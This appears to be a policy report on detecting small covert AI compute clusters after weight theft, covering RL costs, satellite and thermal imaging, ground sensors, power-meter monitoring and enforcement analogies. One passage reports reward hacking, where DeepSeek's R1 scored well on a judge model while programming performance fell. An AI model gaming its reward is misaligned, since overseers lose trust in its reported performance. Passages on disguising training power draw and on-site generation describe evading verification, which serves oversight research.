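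How much a model can learn from 10²³ FLOP depends on the length of the tasks. If training uses every attempt, each token requires eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. A model with 50 billion active parameters could then make 25 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, enough for very thorough training on short math or programming problems. At a million tokens per attempt, it could make only 250,000, enough for about 16,000 tasks with 16 attempts each.

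### RL's growing share of frontier training

R1's 5 percent is no longer typical of the leading companies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has disclosed using more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. One company's smaller model is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it shows that post-training can use more compute than pretraining.

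RL takes so much compute partly because it gives the model very little feedback per operation. In pretraining, the model gets a small correction from every token, whereas in RL it may write for hours and then learn only whether it succeeded. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a hard task might take a million tokens and yield less than one bit of information, roughly a millionth as much per FLOP as pretraining. This comparison probably understates the value of RL, since learning which of two strategies works on a hard problem can be worth more than learning to predict many words. OpenAI's 18 months of gains suggest the same. Still, the sparse feedback explains why developers need so many attempts to improve a model at long tasks.

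Stolen weights already contain the results of the owner's RL, so the theft is worth more than it was when pretraining used nearly all of the training compute. A small cluster cannot repeat that RL, let alone go well beyond it. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for RL, matching it would take 1,000 H100s more than nine years, even at 35 percent utilization. A thief with 100 chips can add skills to the model but cannot match the owner's next release.

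### What the thief gains and still lacks

Stealing a model saves more than the cost of its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The finished weights reflect what the companies learned from that work, so the thief benefits from it without paying for it.

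The weights don't show which experiments failed, so a thief who wants to train the model further has to rediscover much of this. If the final run used only 10 to 23 percent of the thief's total compute, as it can at an AI company, a project with a 10²³ FLOP final run would occupy 100 H100s for five months to almost a year, instead of the 33 days needed for the run alone. The comparison is crude, because a company's research budget covers many models and a thief may have one narrow goal, but it suggests that a serious program would leave signs for much longer than its final run takes.

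The next constraint is training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on them once would take 43 H100-days, or less than half a day on 100 chips, which is far less work than assembling the examples. DeepSeek had the model write many of them and kept the correct answers, and human annotators checked some of the output. A thief could use the stolen model in the same way, at least in math and programming, where a program can often check the result.

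RL also needs environments, which are sets of tasks, each with software to work in and a way to score the outcome. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI companies, newer labs and startups that build these environments. The interviewees' main worries included reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, and keeping quality up as the number of task builders grows. DeepSeek ran into reward hacking with R1 when it used a model to judge how helpful the answers were. The scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, a problem that only staff who know what to measure would catch.

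Even the richest developers buy help with reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on it. A state could assemble a team of specialists, and a rival AI company already has one. A criminal group probably has neither the people nor the training environments, so its further training would likely stop at fine-tuning. Recruiting specialists and buying training tasks may be easier for investigators to notice than the extra chips.

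### Sixteen chips and a satellite company

A Chinese company's image-recognition project shows that a very small cluster can do work that governments care about. Chang Guang Satellite Technology operates Jilin-1, a commercial network of satellites that photograph the Earth in fine detail. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by the company's researchers, describes five models with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, built for tasks such as recognizing objects and spotting changes between images. The company trained them on 15 million images, using 16 Nvidia A800s for 150 days. The A800 is a version of the older A100 chip that Nvidia made for China, and 16 of them equal about five H100s in arithmetic speed. With the rest of their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 10 kW.

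The models were the company's own, used no stolen weights, and are hundreds of times smaller than a leading language model. They are of interest because of a customer. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites an April 2026 *Financial Times* report that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had agreed to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese-built satellite. The newspaper linked the satellite to surveillance of American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China denied the report. In May the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying imagery that supported Iranian military operations.

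On December 3, 2026, CNBC connected the satellite to the 16 chips. CNBC could not tell whether the model had analyzed any images tied to Iranian attacks, and The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not establish that Iran used it. It is also unclear when the researchers got the chips. The US tightened its restrictions on several Nvidia chips in October 2023, and Nvidia told CNBC that it had followed the export rules in supplying its Chinese customers. The number of chips and the length of the run are public only because the researchers listed them in their paper.

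## What can satellites, aircraft and ground sensors see of a small cluster?

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they shut down unless something carries that heat out of the building. The sixteen chips that trained Chang Guang's models, together with their servers and cooling, gave off roughly 10 kW, about as much as an American home's central air conditioner can remove. A cluster of 100 H100s gives off 100 kW or a little more. At midday on a clear day, about 100 square meters of roof receives that much heat from the sun, so a supermarket with a 2,000-square-meter roof receives about twenty times as much as the cluster produces.

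A cluster of 10,000 H100s could fit in a building the size of that supermarket, but it gives off at least 10 MW of heat, five times what the midday sun delivers to the roof. An ordinary building can't shed that much heat through its roof and walls, so the operator has to install large cooling machines outdoors. A searcher can look for these machines in ordinary photographs, which don't show the heat itself.

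### Cooling equipment at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling in manufacturers' data center designs with the equipment that a US government survey found on ordinary commercial buildings. A 10 MW data center typically has large chillers, which refrigerate water to cool the whole building, and cooling towers, which remove the heat by evaporating water into moving air. Towers are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. At 1 MW, designers use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with fans and need no tower. At 100 kW, a few air conditioners are enough, and their outdoor units look like those of any commercial air conditioner of the same capacity.

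| Cluster | Heat | Roof area that gets as much midday sun | Usual cooling | US commercial buildings with such equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 10,000 m² | cooling towers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 1,000 m² | air-cooled chillers | 3% (central chillers of any kind) |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | 100 m² | packaged air conditioners | 43% |

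A packaged air conditioner is the all-in-one metal box on the roofs of many shops and schools. About 2.5 million of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States have one. Central chillers are much rarer, but 3 percent of commercial buildings still have them. That is around 180,000 buildings, including hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a row of cooling towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building would look out of place, because most towers belong to much larger buildings. This is a useful clue, but three percent of buildings below 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, which is well over 150,000 buildings. A searcher would therefore have to judge whether the towers are too big for the building, not just whether there are any. The clue doesn't help with large buildings, where towers are normal.

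At the benchmark rate, 1 MW of GB300s could run almost 29,000 coding agents, yet from above their cooling would resemble a hotel's.

### Estimating a site's power from its fans

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, describes in its *Methodology* how it measures data centers from above. Its researchers start with a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or an entry in someone else's database, and then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

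Cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. A 1 MW cluster usually has no substation, because a single transformer of the kind that serves an office block can supply that much power. Backup generators don't distinguish it from a hospital or cold store, which have them too.

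Once the researchers have found a site, they identify the type of cooling, count the units, and measure the fans. This works best with images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

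IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its IT equipment. Unless it has better information, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

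One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their capacity is 210.5 MW, within 1 percent of the roughly 212 MW implied by the cooling water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute. Each fan accounts for about 15 MW, 1.5 times the roughly 10 MW that a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need. A 10 MW site could therefore have only a few fairly small towers, which makes it less conspicuous than Koopmanschap and Barten's description of tall tower arrays suggests.

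The model is not always this accurate, because the real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch found that its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, but it had adjusted the model using those same values, so the comparison overstates the model's accuracy. A further analysis put 80 percent of the IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch once got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

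In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain explained that the group relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, so even a very large site can lack the most useful visual clue. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

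Power is also only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought, but a searcher who finds a secret site may not know who owns it. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a campus in China at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 with its cooling uses only 1 to 1.4 kW, so a searcher who assumed the site used H100s would overestimate its computing capacity.

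Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

This percentage is not a detection rate, because much of the computing power Epoch hasn't covered is probably in places it hasn't examined yet. Epoch starts with public leads and prioritizes the largest sites. It also acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which is a hundred times the size of a 1,000-chip cluster. Counting fans could still work for a small building if a searcher already has its address, but finding the address is harder because the operator of a covert cluster won't announce it.

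### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two well-known sites to find out what satellite images add to public information. The first is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun. Free images with 10-meter pixels, taken a day earlier, showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August, unless the company meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

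The second site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 AI chips. A map published by the local utility listed one substation's capacity as 150 MW. The analyst noticed a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it could supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch's estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

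Both cases suggest that satellite images are useful for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that they are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. Images are most informative during construction, when large changes are visible and the foundation layout can show how many rows of servers the operator plans. Small clusters often go into existing buildings, so there may be no construction to see.

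### Can software search a whole country?

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, photographing the contiguous United States (eight million square kilometers) once would cost about $120 million. Images sharp enough to count fans would cost more, but a government with its own satellites could afford them. Picking out a few buildings among millions would be harder, because no team of analysts could do it by eye.

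Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, tried to automate the search for data centers. In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to recognize them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

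Four misses are too few to show that the task is impossible. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The 10 MW limit is also approximate, because the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

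Their account doesn't give the number of large sites in the test or the false alarm rate, which matters more for a national search. A classifier that found every hidden cluster and wrongly flagged only one ordinary building in a hundred would produce 60,000 false alarms among six million commercial buildings. If the country had ten hidden clusters, an inspector would have to visit about 6,000 flagged buildings for each one found. With one false alarm per 10,000 buildings, the list would shrink to about 600, which a domestic regulator could check in a few months. A foreign intelligence service, which can't openly inspect the buildings, would find even that list difficult.

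*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on free satellite pictures of infrastructure around the world, with 10-meter pixels. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6 percent on data centers. F1 combines the share of real data centers that the model found with the share of its data center labels that were right. The test was much easier than a search because each picture was centered on a known piece of infrastructure. The model had to tell data centers from things like airports, train stations and solar farms, but not from warehouses or supermarkets.

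The examples also came from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, so somebody had already noticed these data centers. The resolution of the images is a further obstacle to finding small clusters. A 2,000-square-meter building covers twenty pixels, while a 12-meter container that could hold 100 H100s covers less than a third of one.

Researchers have searched whole countries for other kinds of structures. Microsoft used aerial images to map poultry barns across the continental United States, and *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped solar farms and wind turbines worldwide. These structures look distinctive, but removing the false positives still took a lot of work. A small cluster has no distinctive shape, so the same approach would probably work much less well.

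Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking AI chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers. They still recommend monitoring both, partly because operators may be able to train a model across several sites, which would make each building smaller and harder to recognize.

### What does a thermal camera add?

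Warmer surfaces give off more infrared radiation, so a thermal camera can show whether cooling equipment is running as well as where it is. The British company SatVu offers thermal satellite images with 3.5-meter pixels and launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that its images reveal which cooling units and substation equipment are active, and whether a data center opened when its owner says it did.

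SatVu has a commercial interest in these claims, but the basic idea is sound. Its main example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) released as showing activity inside a data center. Bitcoin chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so the image could not have shown which kind of chip the building contained or what the chips were computing.

Thermal imaging works less well on small sites. A 3.5-meter pixel covers 12 square meters, roughly the footprint of a rooftop cooling unit that can remove 100 kW of heat. In a commercial district, the unit would appear as one warm spot among many. Much of its heat leaves as warm air, which is almost transparent to a thermal camera, so the camera mostly measures the temperature of the unit's metal. On a sunny day, the surrounding roof may be just as warm.

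Night images would probably help, especially in winter. An office needs little cooling at 3 a.m. in January, while a cluster doing the same work as at noon needs just as much. Repeated images could therefore rule out many ordinary buildings, but not those with equipment that runs around the clock, such as cold stores, hospitals, bakeries and telephone exchanges. An operator who disguised the heat would further weaken a signal that is already faint at 100 kW.

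Coverage is limited too. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States once would take about 500,000 images, and identifying buildings that stay warm would take several passes. Clouds block thermal infrared, although the company advertises monitoring "regardless of weather." A satellite also sees a given place only when it passes overhead. Independent research on data centers is still at an early stage. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, November 2025) lists a study of how data centers' heat changes over time as future work.

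### Aircraft

A plane or drone can photograph details a few centimeters across and capture the sides of a building as well as its roof. That may be enough to identify the model of a chiller and look up its capacity, which would make a power estimate much more accurate. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October. Satellites could therefore have counted the original 35 too, but turbines are much larger than the equipment outside a small cluster.

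Drones can also carry thermal cameras much closer than satellites can. SynMax, which sells data on energy and construction projects, has published two such drone surveys. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW hall whose cooling units were installed but cold, although its reported start date was October 2025. *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* reports that a 100 MW hall was running on July 15, 2026, about two weeks before its reported start. Both examples are the vendor's own and come from sites at least 500 times the size of a 100 kW cluster. They show that a close thermal view can establish whether equipment is running, but not that it can distinguish a small cluster from a supermarket's refrigeration.

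If the operator isn't trying to hide the cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten rate aircraft as partly effective at detecting 1,000 H100-equivalents and expect satellites to fail. At 100, they expect both to fail because nothing on the outside of the building is unusual. If the operator is trying to hide it, they rate both methods as only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at 10,000, though they caution that the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

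A regulator can fly over a suspect building in its own country several times, in different seasons and at night, and compare the results with permits and other records. A hostile state can close its airspace to such flights. Even at home, the regulator needs a reason to choose that building. SynMax uses satellites to decide which sites to inspect by drone, but its customers already know where those sites are.

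### Microphones, seismometers and antennas

Searchers who suspect a particular building can put sensors on the ground nearby. Microphones can pick up the sound of fans and compressors, and seismometers can pick up their vibration. Antennas can detect radio noise from power supplies, and magnetic sensors can detect the current in supply cables. Intelligence agencies call such techniques measurement and signature intelligence, or MASINT. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical MASINT. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss it briefly and don't estimate the smallest cluster it could detect, but they note that concealment can suppress the signals.

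These sensors can't search a country, mainly because their range is too short. Sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that produces 70 decibels at 10 meters, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, would be down to about 40 decibels at 300 meters, which is hard to pick out from a city's background noise. Even if every microphone could reliably cover that radius, a city of 1,000 square kilometers would need about 3,500 of them. They would also pick up cooling equipment at every supermarket, hotel and cold store. Vibration and radio sensors would pick up ordinary equipment too, since compressors vibrate and electronics give off radio noise.

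A sensor can be much more useful beside a single building. If the fans of a supposedly empty warehouse run at a steady speed through a week of winter nights, something inside is producing a lot of heat. That evidence could justify a warrant or an inspection, but it doesn't identify the heat source. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about submerged sites, where listening works slightly better than thermal imaging but the sound is hard to attribute to a data center.

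Magnetic sensors come closest to measuring a cluster's power use directly, because the field around a supply cable rises and falls with the current. An investigator without access to the utility's records could use one to learn roughly what the electricity meter would show. But the field fades quickly with distance, so someone would have to place the sensor almost against the cable.

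## Would electricity use give a small cluster away?

A utility already measures for every customer what an investigator would measure with a sensor on the supply cable. A cluster of 100 H100s that draws 100 kW all year uses 100 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 MWh, about as much as 80 American homes. At 13 cents per kWh, a typical commercial price in the United States, the bill is around $9,500 a month. That would be normal for a supermarket but extraordinary for a house, so electricity records are most useful when a customer's consumption is unusual for the type of building.

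### What the meter records

An old mechanical meter gives the utility one number a month. A smart meter usually stores a reading every 15 to 60 minutes, so the utility can also see how consumption changes over the day. Most businesses use much more electricity when they are open. Koopmanschap and Barten say the typical sign of a computing site is a high load that hardly changes between day and night.

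Whether a small cluster fits that description depends on what it is doing. Agents working around the clock draw nearly constant power. A chatbot for office staff is busiest during working hours, so its load rises and falls with the load of the offices around it. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power use of H100 servers ten times a second, then simulated a whole data center whose demand followed its users' daily and weekly habits. Queued jobs can fill the quiet hours. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, found that mixing queued jobs with inference made total demand steadier, although it still changed quickly over short periods.

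Power use during training also looks flat in hourly readings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a steady industrial load, because the chips run near full power for days or months. It would therefore be hard to tell from smart meter readings whether a site was training a model, running steady inference, or cooling a refrigerated warehouse.

A faster meter could pick up the regular power swings of training. In each training step, the chips compute together at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The swings are smaller in inference because fewer servers may work in step, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

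*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for the training rhythm in a whole facility's power draw. The rhythm drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so the program uses a sonar method for tracking a tone that changes pitch. With five minutes of simulated data, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the cases without one. When the simulated operator tried to disguise the training, the best strategy hid it in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. With a full day of data, the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, disguised training also needed roughly two to four times as much computation.

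This is a promising way to monitor a known data center, but it wouldn't help a utility find a small hidden one. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, while a 15-minute reading averages over about 900 training steps. The simulated training run also used 90 percent of the site's AI power, and other machines with a similar cycle can trigger false detections. Most importantly, a thief may do little conventional training, and most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference.

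Finer measurements reveal more, but they require attaching a probe to the hardware, so an investigator would have to find the cluster first. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one H200 ten million times a second and could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

### Who else uses 100 kW around the clock?

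| Cluster | Electricity per year | Equivalent in US homes | Ordinary customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (10 kW) | 88 MWh | 8 | restaurants, small shops |
| 100 H100s (100 kW) | 876 MWh | 80 | small supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 8.8 GWh | 800 | hospitals, cold-storage warehouses |
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 88 GWh | 8,000 | paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |

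Ordinary data centers are the closest match to a covert cluster at every size from 100 kW up. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 MW and that 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 100 kW, with 70 percent confidence in each range. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that the number above 1 MW is between 1,325 and 30,000.

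The count of small sites is rough because companies rarely report the data centers they run for themselves. Pilz and Heim checked it against industry directories of colocation sites, which rent space to other companies. One directory listed about 2,200 sites and another more than 8,500. If colocation sites make up 40 percent of all data centers, the totals would be about 5,500 and 21,250. Pilz and Heim expected both directories to miss many sites, especially in China, and companies have built many more data centers since 2023. A treaty that required states to declare their data centers would let inspectors remove most of these sites from a list of suspects.

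Inspectors would still have to consider all the other customers with steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of comparable businesses in the United States in the millions, which is probably too high. American commercial customers use about 1,400 TWh a year, enough to supply only 1.6 million sites at a steady 100 kW, even if every other business used nothing. The number is more likely in the hundreds of thousands. That is still too many for inspectors to visit, but a utility could shorten the list by looking for steady loads in buildings that shouldn't have them, such as vacant shops or dry-goods warehouses.

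If the operator makes no effort to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring as effective for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100. They expect satellite images to fail at 1,000, so power monitoring is more useful at that size. They recommend combining the two, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far more electricity than an ordinary building would.

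### Bitcoin mines in Malaysian shops

Searches for illegal bitcoin mines are the closest real test of whether hidden computers can be found. A mining machine repeats one kind of calculation day and night for a chance to earn new bitcoins. Iranian figures imply that each machine draws about 3.3 kW, so 30 machines draw as much as a cluster of 100 H100s. Illegal miners also keep their machines in the sort of building that could hold a small cluster.

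Between 2020 and August 2025, Malaysian authorities found 13,827 premises that were using electricity illegally to mine bitcoin, Malay Mail (2025) reported. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports that large-scale seizures of mining machines have continued.

Malaysian police have found some crypto-mining operations through electricity readings and others through reports from the public. In 2022 they seized 135 machines from two shophouses after the utility noticed suspicious readings, according to The Star's *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions* (2022). In the state of Perlis, they found 259 machines at seven premises after the public reported power disruptions, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Police bust illegal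 bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment*. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) also describes drones that look for unexpected heat, police with handheld sensors, and neighbors who complain about strange noises. Miners left one largely empty shopping mall only after a video of their operation spread on TikTok.

Police caught some crypto mines quickly. In July 2026 they raided four rented premises in Johor where 71 machines had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). At 3.3 kW each, the machines would have drawn about 60 kW per building, less than a cluster of 100 H100s draws.

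The Perlis mines probably ran for much longer. The utility estimated its losses there at RM15.55 million, which at about half a ringgit per kWh is 31 GWh. The 259 machines would have taken around four years to use that much. This estimate is rough, since the miners may have had more machines earlier, but it suggests that even a site using stolen electricity can go unnoticed for years.

The main reason not to apply Malaysia's results to AI clusters is that all 13,827 premises were stealing power. The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025) explains that Malaysia has no specific law on mining, and that the offense is tampering with or bypassing a meter. A miner who pays for electricity and taxes is operating legally, so the authorities have no reason to look for one. The figures also don't give a detection rate for thieves. A telecoms expert quoted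 in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) pointed out that the losses cover only sites that somebody found and inspected.

Utilities can also detect electricity theft by comparing meter readings. Tenaga Nasional has put meters on some of the transformers that supply local groups of customers. If more electricity flows through a transformer than those customers' meters record, someone is probably stealing it. This method would not reveal a cluster whose operator pays for its electricity.

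Malaysia's energy minister credited transformer meters and smart meters with raising the number of electricity theft cases detected from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026). Those cases include theft of every kind, and most were probably too small to be bitcoin mines. The 5,133 cases over the five years cost the utility RM41 million, or about RM8,000 each, compared with RM330,000 for the average mining site.

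The operator of an AI cluster would have little reason to steal electricity. For a bitcoin miner, power is the main running cost, and the machines are cheap. Police valued the equipment from the Perlis raids at RM958,000, or roughly $240,000. Enough H100s to draw the same power would rent for around $1 million a month. At American commercial prices, electricity adds less than a tenth to the cost of renting the chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can also pay for the power.

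### Iran's miners and the internet outage

Iran is closer to the case of an operator who pays for electricity, because mining there without a license is illegal even if the miner doesn't bypass the meter. ForkLog reports that, according to the head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor, most illegal miners pose as industrial facilities to get cheaper power. Those miners may be paying a subsidized bill, in which case the utility has to recognize that they aren't the industrial facilities they claim to be.

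The Iranian utility, Tavanir, has had partial success in finding illegal cryptocurrency mining machines. It reported seizing more than 240,000 over three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) cites an estimate that three times as many were still running, which would mean Iran had caught about a quarter. Official figures for active machines vary widely, from 427,000 in Iroon's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* to the more than 900,000 that Tavanir has also claimed. Those figures put the share caught between about a fifth and a third.

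Some of the mines were small. Iroon reports that investigators found 104 in Tehran Province, with a total load of 3,359 kW. That averages 32 kW each, about the power of three H100 servers. The figures don't include how many mines were paying for electricity or how many the utility found from its own records.

Tavanir based its estimate of 900,000 machines on an internet outage during Iran's conflict with Israel. National electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW during the outage, and Tavanir attributed the drop to illegal miners going offline, though some of it may have come from other businesses that the war or the outage had closed. The drop gave a rough idea of how much mining was going on but not where. An outage would not necessarily stop an AI cluster, since a model can run without an internet connection.

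The utility relies heavily on tips from the public to find individual sites, and offers rewards of up to about $2,300 for them. A Tavanir official said that mines are hard to identify, especially in large industrial areas, and that public cooperation had been crucial, Iran International reported. Tips would probably be less useful for finding AI clusters, because neighbors are more likely to notice a mine that causes blackouts than a cluster with an adequate power supply.

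### Cannabis, electricity bills and the right to privacy

Police have also used electricity records to look for people growing cannabis indoors. Ten 1 kW grow lamps draw about as much power as one AI server, but the lamps run on a schedule, typically 12 hours a day once the plants flower, while a busy server runs all the time. Either would stand out in a house, where average consumption is about 1.2 kW. Investigators would still have to rule out electric cars, heated pools and lawful home businesses.

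Investigators also used thermal cameras. In 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in Florence, Oregon, scanned his home from the street. The roof over the garage and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house. The agents used the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and that the agents had needed a warrant. The rule applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. A U.S. regulator therefore can't legally scan a neighborhood's houses for hidden servers to gather evidence for a warrant.

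This protection matters less for larger clusters. An American house typically has a 200-amp, 240-volt supply, or 48 kW, enough for about four H100 servers if nothing else is running. A cluster of 100 chips would probably have to go into a commercial building, and American law gives businesses less protection from outside observation than it gives homes.

*Kyllo* did not forbid police to ask for electricity bills, but detailed meter data raises a separate privacy problem. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its smart meters recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone. A program designed to find illegal AI clusters would be harder to defend as reasonable.

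A program in Sacramento, California, resembled the search a regulator might want. Over about a decade, the city's public utility gave police more than 33,000 tips about households that used a lot of electricity, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that challenged the program in court. In November 2025 a judge ruled that state law allowed the utility to share such data for an ongoing investigation but not for a general search of its customers. A regulator in California would therefore need some other reason to suspect a household before asking for its records.

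### Generators, cover businesses and state utilities

Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring as only partly effective against an operator who actively conceals a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective if the cluster has 10,000 or fewer. The simplest reason they give is that the operator can generate electricity on-site, so the utility's meter doesn't record it. They add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make on-site generation look normal.

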